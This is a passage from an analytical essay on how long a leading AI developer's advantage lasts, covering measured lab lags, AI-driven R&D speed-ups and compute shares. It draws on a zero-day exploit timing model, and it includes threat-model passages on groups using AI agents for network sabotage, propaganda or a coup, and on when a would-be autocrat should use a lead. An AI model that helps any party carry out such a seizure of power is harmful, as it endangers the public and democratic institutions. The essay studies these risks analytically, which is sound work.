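Other parts of catching up are harder to speed up. A human spy needs time to win promotion inside an organisation. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, a reader suggested that a few months might be too short for a slower team to learn to use stolen code as skilfully as the people who wrote it. The follower also has to train its own model unless it steals a finished one. If training takes two months and the leader's effective compute doubles every month, the follower's finished model will be a factor of four behind, even if the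 follower knew everything the leader knew when training began. But the leader also needs time for training, which may keep its effective compute from doubling that quickly.

The measured lags give some evidence about which effect has been stronger. The midpoint of the AI Security Institute's range for the lag in hacking fell by about a third between the open models of 2025 and those of 2026. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag in general ability stayed at around four months, though its methods changed. One estimate is that progress at Anthropic doubled in speed over roughly the same period. If lags shrank in proportion to the speed of progress, they should have halved. They seem to have fallen by less, so the gap in ability has probably grown. However, the institute's two ranges overlap, and one company's speed may not represent the whole frontier.

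### Experiments and diminishing returns

A laboratory with a huge number of AI researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If compute stays the same, software progress speeds up about 3.5 times when labour grows tenfold and about 13 times when labour grows a hundredfold. The model puts no ceiling on this speedup because it assumes more labour can always make up for a lack of chips. In reality, some questions may be answerable only with large experiments, and then extra researchers would eventually stop helping.

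A shortage of chips slows the leader, but it may slow a follower more. China, for example, has far less AI computing power than the United States. If experiments become the main constraint, each month of an American lead would be worth less than in a software intelligence explosion, but the lead might last longer.

The acceleration also has to end. Suppose the leader's effective compute doubles every six months, then every month for half a year, then every six months again, and a follower goes through the same stages four months later. When the leader's fast period begins, it is 1.6 times ahead. Its advantage grows to 5 times after two months and 16 times after four, then holds steady until the leader slows down in month six. The follower is still speeding through its own fast period, so the gap falls to 5 times by month eight and 1.6 times by month ten. The leader has a larger advantage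 than usual for about ten months, but the full sixteenfold advantage for only two. By month ten, the follower also has everything the leader had when it slowed down, unless the leader has found a way to stop the follower.

### How far the acceleration has come

By November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI was speeding up their work, but the size of the effect is disputed.

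In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the work of AI agents in its research organisation at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), a November update estimated that agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

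Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its research in August, up from less than 1% in February, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported. The estimate is one of three indicators in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, grouped them into categories, and had Claude investigate how people and AI shared the work. A separate Claude model then assigned the ratings, so the estimate depends on how well Claude can judge its own contribution.

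These numbers measure how much work AI does, which is easier to track than how much that work speeds up AI progress. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than its figures for individual activities, because the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks. It also notes that its researchers ran more experiments in a year when they had much more computing power.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed of AI progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave figures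 from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not show much about messier work. Tadepalli disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and when Tadepalli counts the growth in computing power separately, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half.

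The secrecy also matters for followers, because they need to know the leader's speed as well as its lead to work out how far behind they are. In August Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

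In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The cars in Kokotajlo's example are identical, but if one laboratory speeds up more than its rivals, its lead over them grows in months as well as in capability.

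The speed-ups reported so far modestly widen the gap created by a four-month lead. Suppose that effective compute used to double every six months and that benchmark scores rise by about the same amount with each doubling. The leader then has 1.6 times as much effective compute as its rival without any acceleration, 1.9 times as much on METR's estimate for all developers, and 2.4 times as much on its main estimate for Anthropic.

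Getting to a factor of 16 would require progress six times as fast as before. Cotra reasons that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because growth in training compute has not sped up. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' labour must speed up by the square of that number, or about six to nine times. The same arithmetic for a sixfold acceleration gives roughly 70 to 120 times, before allowing for good ideas getting harder to find. Cotra's very uncertain estimate of the present speed-up at Anthropic is about 10 times, close to the 12 times that its staff informally report. But she also expects faster research to produce better AI researchers, and if the acceleration compounds, her simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

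## What slows a leader's use of its advantage

A leader gains no power from its AI until it uses it, however large its lead. It has to learn what the model can do, trust it enough to act on its work, connect it to organisations and machines, build whatever the plan requires, and get people to comply. Exploitation time is the time these stages take. Some plans skip one or two stages, and AI speeds up some stages much more than others.

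### From a capability to a result

A developer can quickly learn what its model can do on tasks where it can check the answer. An attempt to break into a test network succeeds or fails, and a thousand copies of the model can try overnight. Finding out whether a model gives good advice on splitting an officer corps is much harder, because nobody can run the experiment. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a wide and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. A leader will therefore probably know that its model can hack long before it knows whether the model can plan a political campaign.

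How long it takes to trust the model depends on how serious a mistake would be. Hackers who can try again after a failure need less confidence than plotters who will get one attempt. An owner may even take longer to trust a more capable model if they suspect it has aims of its own. Similarly, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and his co-authors accept this but ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. Some delays that look fixed may exist only because of rules, and a leader who can change those rules can shorten them.

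Connecting a model to an organisation requires software, which AI now writes quickly, but also budgets, contracts, security approvals and access to other people's data. Government procurement, for example, can be very slow. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that major weapons programmes expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. AI could shorten the design, testing and paperwork included in that figure, but officials would still have to give their approval.

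Four months looks shortest when the leader has to build something physical. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took 122 days to build the first part of its Colossus data centre in Memphis. That was unusually fast, and xAI had an empty factory to put it in. Power supply and permits hold most projects back. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so its owner should be willing to pay double the usual price for electricity to open a year sooner. The delays persist despite this incentive. Weapons factories are also slow to increase production. The United States made about 14,000 standard artillery shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Three years later, despite urgent demand and heavy spending, it made about 40,000 a month.

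Some physical work gets faster with practice. In early 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, took about three months to get new hardware running. By the end of the year it took weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The last stage depends on other people's decisions. AI can draft orders, identify likely opponents and write persuasive messages, but it cannot hurry a colonel who is waiting to see who wins before choosing a side. A leader could replace the colonel's soldiers with robots, which don't need persuading, but building them would also take time.

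The stages that AI can't speed up limit how much time it can save. Suppose a plan takes six months of analysis and programming, followed by six months of construction and approvals. If AI does the first half ten times as fast, the plan takes 6.6 months instead of 12. Even an infinitely fast AI would save only another 18 days, so a four-month lead would still run out before the plan was finished.

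A leader can shorten the time it needs to exploit its advantage by preparing before it has the capability. A government that already owns the drones and has appointed loyal commanders may need only the software. It could then act within weeks of getting it, although its opponents might notice the preparations.

### Why AI might change society slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that delays of this kind will set the pace of AI's effects on the world. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and from adoption, when people and organisations decide to use the products. Each step has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, even if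 the methods improve quickly. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

The argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who were won over by GPT-5's disappointing launch might have misunderstood the thesis. In November 2026, with Rishi Bommasani, they wrote that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research. They still thought that human and organisational change would hold back AI's effects more than the technology would. They use the term technological determinism for the opposing view that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles aside. They say many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics hold this view.

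If they are right, a short lead helps little in a contest for customers. A hospital that needs three years to reorganise around AI will still be choosing a supplier when the follower's model arrives. An army that has to retrain its units faces a similar delay. But their evidence comes from technologies that had to spread through many firms and professions before having much effect, and some uses of power don't require that.

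### Ding's historical case

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (2024) that a great power pulls ahead by getting a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, into use throughout its economy. He calls this diffusion, meaning broad adoption within a country rather than the spread of a capability to rivals. The usual explanation is that a country pulls ahead by monopolising innovation in new, fast-growing industries.

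His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* tests the idea on three industrial revolutions. Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by using basic chemical processes and machine tools across many industries. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics, and its income per head peaked in the early 1990s at about 85% of the American level. But computers spread faster through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States.

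Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review the book in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, published in the journal *Asia Policy*. They praise the history but question how far it applies to the present. Daniel Drezner points out that it is hard to know in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that because they take so long to raise productivity, shifts in power begin decades before anyone sees them. Ding answers that researchers can spot such technologies early, for instance by counting how many different kinds of patent use a technology's vocabulary.

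Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a more serious difficulty for applying the theory to AI. They ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers, so that its self-replication drives its spread. In Ding's theory, a country has to educate a broad base of engineers before its firms can use a new technology well, but a copied AI agent needs no schooling. Ding's reply to the reviewers leaves this question open. If agents can do the engineers' work, the lag could be much shorter than it was for electricity.

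Even so, the cases are evidence against the idea that a country can win an economic contest by having the best model for a few months. Germany's and Japan's advantages in their leading industries lasted years. Ding thinks that the United States is well placed to adopt AI broadly and that its policymakers worry too much about inventions leaking to China.

### A small group with its own agents

A small group that runs its own AI agents does not need society to adopt anything. It can instruct a thousand agents on the day the model is ready, without training a workforce or persuading hospitals to use it. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, Eric Drexler, a researcher who has written about AI's strategic effects, argues that before very advanced AI exists, there will be AI that could be decisive in the hands of "ingenious, well-resourced human actors". This claim is weaker than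 technological determinism because the group only has to avoid society's bottlenecks, not remove them.

The argument works well for aims the group can achieve through computers it already has or can break into, such as stealing secrets, sabotaging a rival's network, running a propaganda campaign or speeding up its own AI research. The group still has to learn what its agents can do and decide whether to trust them, but it can skip most of the other stages.

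The argument that a short lead is enough is only partly right for a coup. The plotters do not need businesses to adopt AI, and agents could do much of the planning and surveillance that would otherwise require a large staff who might leak the plan. But the plotters still have to hold the ministries, which takes obedient soldiers or machines that are already built. The argument is weakest for economic dominance, which requires millions of customers, and for a long war, which requires factories. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits do not prevent a group from stealing a government's files in a week, but the group needs officials who keep working if it wants to govern the country afterwards.

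### Resisting before catching up

Followers can resist a leader before their own models are as good. Issawiki's author interprets Paul Christiano's point about strong runners-up to mean that they could fight back fairly effectively while catching up to the leader's current level. By the time they reached it, the leader would be further ahead but would not have won.

A weaker model may be enough for defence because the defender can choose what to protect and how. A ministry can take its most important files off the internet, use an older model to look for intruders, and patch the flaws it finds. Defenders can also rely on measures that don't involve AI, such as guards at a broadcasting station or, between some states, nuclear weapons. A leading AI company is particularly vulnerable if it rents its chips, because the owner can switch off the data centre no matter how capable the model is. Anthropic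 and OpenAI rent almost all their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Followers can also pool what they have. Suppose that the leader holds 25% of the world's AI computing power and everyone else holds 75%, with a model four months behind. If each side's strength is its computing power multiplied by how effectively its AI uses each chip, the leader outweighs a united rest when

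0.25 × *g* > 0.75, or *g* > 3,

where *g* is how many times as effective the leader's AI is per chip. If effectiveness doubles every *d* months, the formula for the capability gap gives *g* = 2^(4/*d*). That exceeds 3 only if *d* is less than 4/log₂3, or about 2.5 months.

If effectiveness used to double every six months, a 2.5-month doubling time is 2.4 times the old pace. METR's main estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was 1.9 times, with an upper bound of 2.8. At 1.9 times, the leader's 25% would be equivalent to 60% in its rivals' hands, so their 75% would still outweigh it. A modest further acceleration would reverse this result.

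The calculation assumes that everyone devotes all their chips to the contest. A leader could free many of its chips without cutting off its customers. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. But taking chips from research would slow the progress that keeps the leader ahead.

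It also assumes that more copies can make up for a worse model. If the weaker model cannot do a task at all, extra copies don't help, and the leader needs less than a threefold advantage. But larger models need more computing power to run, so effectiveness per chip probably rises more slowly than effective compute. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so a side with newer chips may be stronger than its share of raw computing power suggests.

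### Who holds the chips

Google comes closest to the 25% in the example. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned the equivalent of about five million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total. About half of that serves Google's cloud business, which includes outside customers, and Google DeepMind probably uses slightly less than half. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation, and 15% to 20% when combined with Anthropic. The five laboratories with the most chips probably had less than half between them.

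Countries' shares of AI computing power are more lopsided. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the United States has 72% of the computing power acquired since 2022, China has about 10%, and the United States took 78% of what the world added in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI separately estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of chips, excluding smuggled chips and computers they rent abroad.

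The table shows the same calculation for these shares, assuming each holder has a four-month lead over everyone else. Most of them have no such lead now.

| Holder | Share of computing power | Advantage per chip needed to outweigh the rest | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5–10% | 9 to 19 times | under 0.9 to 1.3 months |
| OpenAI | 10–15% | 5.7 to 9 times | under 1.3 to 1.6 months |
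| OpenAI and Anthropic | 15–20% | 4 to 5.7 times | under 1.6 to 2 months |
| Google, using every chip it owns | 25% | 3 times | under 2.5 months |
| United States | 72% | none | any |

An American government that could direct every chip on its territory would have more AI capacity than the rest of the world combined, even without a lead. To do the same, a company would need much faster progress than anyone has yet measured, or a larger share of the chips, which it could hardly get in four months. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total grows about 3.3 times a year. If a leader with 25% of that total quadrupled its capacity each year, as OpenAI recently did, its share after four months would still be less than 27%.

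The table also overstates a leading company's advantage, because its closest competitors may be only two weeks behind. Suppose that effectiveness doubles every two months. The leader has 25% of the chips, close rivals with another 25% are two weeks behind, and the owners of the remaining 50% are four months behind. Measured in chips running the leader's model, the leader has 25, the close rivals have 21 and everyone else has 12.5. The leader's competitors therefore have 33.5 combined, whereas they would have less than the leader if they were all four months behind. If the close rivals let everyone else run their model, the combined total rises to 63, so sharing the second-best model could matter even more than sharing chips.

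### Why followers may not unite in time

These totals matter little if the chips' owners stay out of the contest. If the owners of only half of the other 75% of the chips join, the leader needs to be 1.5 times as effective per chip to match them. A four-month lead makes it 1.6 times as effective even at the old six-month doubling time, so it would win without any acceleration.

Many chip owners would have reasons to stay out. Their chips are busy with paying work, much of it unrelated to the best AI models. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half its AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Some owners also earn money from the leader. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of another. An owner with a contract like that could do a great deal to stop its customer,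 but would lose a lot of money if it acted on mistaken suspicions.

Companies that resist the leader also protect those that don't, and the first to object may lose its access to the best model. A leader can exploit this by offering each company a separate deal. Governments have the same problem, and they may distrust one another more than they distrust the leader, as the United States and China might. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want democracies to pool their energy, capital and supply chains, but their plan is for building data centres over years, and no group of countries could negotiate it during an emergency.

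Even followers who want to cooperate have little time. If they need a month to notice what the leader is doing and two more to agree on a response, only one month of a four-month lead remains. Some followers may have no stake in the outcome. If a coup happened outside the United States, most of the world's chips would be in other countries, and their owners might do nothing until it was over.

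## When to use an advantage that will not last: the zero-day exploit analogy

A leader that expects rivals to catch up has to choose between using its advantage now and waiting for a better moment. It may waste the advantage on something minor if it acts too early, or lose it before using it if it waits too long. Intelligence agencies have faced this choice for years with zero-day exploits, which attack software through flaws unknown to those who could fix them. An exploit works only while the defenders are unaware of the flaw, and using it may alert them.

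A short AI lead resembles a zero-day exploit in that it is valuable only until others can do the same thing, and using it may make that happen sooner. Rivals can distil a model that is on sale, and opponents can prepare once they have seen what it can do.

### A model of when to act

Axelrod and Iliev modeled this choice mathematically in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014). Each year, the holder of an exploit knows the current *stakes* (*s*), meaning how much there is to gain from using it now, but for later years knows only how likely each value is. The exploit's *persistence* (*P*) is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder leaves it unused, and its *stealth* (*S*) is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder uses it now.

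The holder chooses a threshold, *T*, and uses the exploit whenever the stakes are at least that high. *G*(*T*) is the average gain on those occasions. A gain next year is worth less than the same gain today, so the holder multiplies next year's gain by a discount factor, *w*.

Let *V* be the value of having a working exploit. In a year when the stakes reach the threshold, the exploit is worth *G*(*T*) + *wSV*, because the holder collects the gain and may still have the exploit afterwards. In any other year it is worth *wPV*. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and solving for *V* gives

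*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *w*(*P* − *S*)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Each year's roll sets the stakes at 1 to 6, the discount factor is 0.9, and using the exploit halves its chance of survival, so *S* = *P*/2. If persistence is 0.8 and the holder waits for a 3 or more, the chance of using the exploit in a given year is 4/6 and the average gain from using it is 4.5. The top of the fraction is then 3, the bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, and the exploit is worth 5.77. The table gives its value for other choices, with the best in each column in bold.

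| Lowest roll at which the holder acts | *P* = 0.1 | *P* = 0.5 | *P* = 0.8 | *P* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.66** | **4.52** | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3.52 | **4.52** | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 4.29 | **5.77** | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 3.77 | 5.43 | **7.69** |
| 5 | 1.98 | 2.93 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 1.70 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

An exploit that will probably be useless next year is worth using on any roll. If an unused exploit would last forever, the holder should wait for a 4.

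The reasoning behind these thresholds fits in one line. Acting now brings *s* + *wSV* and waiting brings *wPV*, so it pays to act whenever

*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

The right-hand side is what the holder gives up by using the exploit now, which depends on how much more likely the exploit is to survive if left unused. The holder gives up little when persistence is low, because the exploit will probably stop working anyway, or when stealth is nearly as high as persistence, because using the exploit barely reduces its chance of surviving. With persistence at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1.

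The best time to act also depends on how the stakes are distributed. A criminal who sells stolen card numbers can expect about the same profit every year and should start at once. In international politics, a few events matter far more than the rest, which Axelrod and Iliev represent by changing the payoffs on the die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With these payoffs and persistence at 0.8, the holder should wait for a roll of at least 4 instead of 3.

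### Stuxnet and Saudi Aramco

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. No government has officially admitted responsibility, though many people attribute it to the United States and Israel. The worm relied on four zero-day exploits, and fixes by Iran's suppliers to any of them would have weakened it, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers had worked hard on stealth, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran's nuclear programme was worth much more before Iran had a bomb than afterwards. All of this favoured using the worm as soon as possible, which is apparently what happened. Axelrod and Iliev put the resulting delay to the programme at about six months.

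The attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran, had little stealth. It hit 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Low stealth is normally a reason to wait, but Axelrod and Iliev suggest that soon after the discovery of Stuxnet, Iran's leaders felt they had to show they were not passive, which made the stakes high enough to justify immediate use.

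They also describe a case that does not fit the model. In 2010 China, which supplied 97% of the world's rare earth exports, stopped exporting them to Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines elsewhere, and China could not use the same threat again. China's dominance would probably have lasted for years if it had not stopped the exports, so according to the model it should have waited for a more important dispute. An AI company that threatened to cut off a government's access to its AI might also get a quick concession, followed by a rush to find other suppliers.

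These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Axelrod and Iliev had no independent measure of the stakes. They could explain almost any early attack by saying the attacker thought the stakes were high. Paulson and Griffin similarly object in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that the stakes are too poorly defined to be useful, and that every situation counts as high-stakes in a polarised political environment.

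Paulson and Griffin's own model leaves out the stakes and adds losses. The attacker chooses when to attack, gains for as long as the attack stays hidden, and suffers a loss in each period after it is discovered. Their example of such a loss is the German reaction to the alleged American tapping of Angela Merkel's phone. They prove that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should act either immediately or never. Delay can only reduce the value of a worthwhile attack, and it does not make a bad attack worthwhile.

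For less predictable gains, they simulated 10,000 random paths, each ten periods long, and counted how often each date turned out best. They picked the best date after seeing the whole path, which a real attacker can't do, so the counts are less useful than they look. Their account of Aramco also has the problem they found in the earlier model. They conclude from Iran's immediate attack that it must have expected a very large gain or been very unsure about future gains.

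Axelrod and Iliev's idea that acting can bring a loss is still useful for an AI lead. In their model, the worst result of using an exploit is that it stops working, but people who attempt a coup and fail can lose their freedom and their company as well as their lead.

### What the model implies for an AI lead

Nobody has measured the persistence or stealth of an AI lead, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose a lead has an even chance of surviving each four-month period. Its chance of surviving a year is then 0.5³, or 0.125. With the original die and the same assumption about stealth, the leader does best by acting whatever the stakes. That policy is worth 3.71, compared with 3.57 for waiting for a roll of 2 or more.

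The result depends on how often opportunities come. If the leader can roll every month instead of every year, the same lead has a persistence of 0.84 per roll, and the leader should wait for a 3. A four-month lead is therefore long in a political crisis that produces an opening every week, but short for someone waiting for an annual budget or an election.

It pays to wait for a rare and very valuable opportunity, such as the chance to seize a state. Suppose five faces of the die stand for ordinary uses worth 1 each, and the sixth for a chance to seize power. With one roll a year and a persistence of 0.8, it pays to skip the ordinary uses if power is worth more than about six times as much as an ordinary use, and the threshold rises to about 96 times with a persistence of 0.125. Someone who wants to rule a country might well value power that highly, so a short lead does not by itself mean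 that its holder will act on the first opportunity.

However, a would-be autocrat may not need to wait for an opportunity. Axelrod and Iliev treat the stakes as outside the attacker's control, but a government can provoke a crisis or bring forward an emergency law. If it can do that whenever it likes, its position is closer to the criminal's, and it has a reason to start early because its lead might disappear.

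### How long secret flaws last

Before AI could find flaws, exploits lasted much longer than AI leads do now. The main evidence is Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study that used a private research group's data on 207 exploits it had developed between 2002 and 2016. An exploit and the flaw behind it lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. If the risk of disclosure is the same every year, an average of 6.9 years corresponds to a yearly persistence of about 0.87, which means waiting for a 3 on the original die.

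In a typical year, outsiders independently discovered and published 5.7% of the flaws the group was holding. The figure was less than 1% for a typical 90-day period and 40% over the full 14 years. Once the group had found a flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build an exploit, according to Federal Times (2017). That is negligible compared with seven years, but almost a fifth of a four-month lead.

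Ablon presented the study under the same title at the Black Hat security conference and warned that the results apply only to similar collections of exploits. Clary (2017, *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*) pointed out that the study measured how often flaws became public, whereas an intelligence agency also wants to know how often a foreign agency has found them in secret. The study also doesn't cover theft, and thieves had recently taken hacking tools from American agencies.

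In 2026, several people who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, described a much higher rate of rediscovery. Willy Tarreau said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day, most of them correct (quoted in Willison, 2026). Every day, he said, two people reported the same bug, which had never happened before. Greg KH reported in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that different groups were finding the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. According to the kernel's new documentation, as reported in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. Tom's Hardware reported that Torvalds, who created Linux, concluded that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret".

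In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev reasoned that more searching for flaws would lower each exploit's persistence, and that holders would then use exploits sooner and for smaller stakes. d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, says the market now works this way. d'Antoine calls an exploit a "half-day" if it is still secret but lies in software that AI systems search so heavily that someone else will probably find it soon. Buyers, d'Antoine argues, have to use a half-day quickly because they don't know when it will stop working. d'Antoine runs an offensive security company and knows the trade, but offers a forecast of where it is heading, without data on how long exploits now last.

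The Linux reports are better evidence, though they concern flaws that many people can find with the same widely available tools. A flaw that only an unreleased model can find may stay secret for longer, perhaps until a rival has an equally good model. A stockpile of such flaws would then expire at about the same time as the AI lead that produced it. A leader whose hacking ability is six months ahead of open models would see a typical exploit's life fall from seven years to about six months, and would have far less reason to save its exploits for a crisis.

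### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

Security companies more often measure a different window, the *time to exploit*. It usually runs from the day a flaw becomes public, or the day a fix comes out, to the first known attack. A negative number means the attack came before the disclosure or fix.

This window has shrunk a great deal. Google put the average at 63 days for 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Google's security firm Mandiant estimated an average of minus seven days for 2025. The Zero Day Clock, a public dataset that pairs 3,549 flaws with known exploits, has a median of zero days for 2025. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces this median but cautions that an exact zero comes partly from rounding to whole days, and that the data do not prove AI caused the decline.

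Most of the fall since 2018 came before AI was good at finding flaws. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 to be the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. The telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a yearly study of data breaches, did blame AI, announcing in 2026 that attackers were using it to shrink the time for defence "from months to mere hours", as quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*. But CPO Magazine (2026) notes that Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the year's big advances in AI.

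In the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, but the number of exploited flaws rose by only 10%. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in that period. Attackers had exploited 23% of them by the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. This is still much longer than the Zero Day Clock's median, probably because Garrity's count includes old flaws that attackers had only just started to use. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

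*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), co-written by researchers at the American standards agency NIST, examined more than 300,000 software flaws published over a decade and the timelines of about 1,400 disclosures that researchers had coordinated with software makers. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but it found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack.

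One reason may be that defenders had the best tool first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these firms more than doubled their disclosures compared with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. The share fell largely because the firms disclosed more flaws, and attackers mostly left the extra ones alone. Some of those might otherwise have become zero-day exploits later, but it is too early to know.

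These datasets include only attacks that someone noticed, so they can't show how long a secret exploit lasts when its owner is careful. In an early study, Dumitraș and a colleague searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 zero-day attacks that had lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months. Google counted 100 zero-day exploits used in real attacks in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). Those numbers give no sign that attackers were using up their stockpiles before AI made them worthless, though the count ends before 2026.

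### Where an AI lead differs from an exploit

An AI company that loses its lead can win it back with its next model. States also replace exploits that stop working, but they have to keep paying to do so. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years. Paulson and Griffin thought that anyone unwilling to keep developing new weapons had to be ready to use each one as soon as it was finished.

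The leading AI companies already develop new models continuously, and the lead among them has changed hands many times. Suppose that a company which loses its lead has a chance *r* of being back in front a year from now. Its chance of having a lead next year is then

*P* + (1 − *P*)*r*.

With *P* = 0.125 and *r* = 0.8, this comes to 0.825. The company has much less reason to hurry, because another chance will probably come. If using the lead does not affect its ability to build the next model, it also has little reason to hold back, since it can expect a new lead either way. It should then act whatever the stakes, as it would without renewal.

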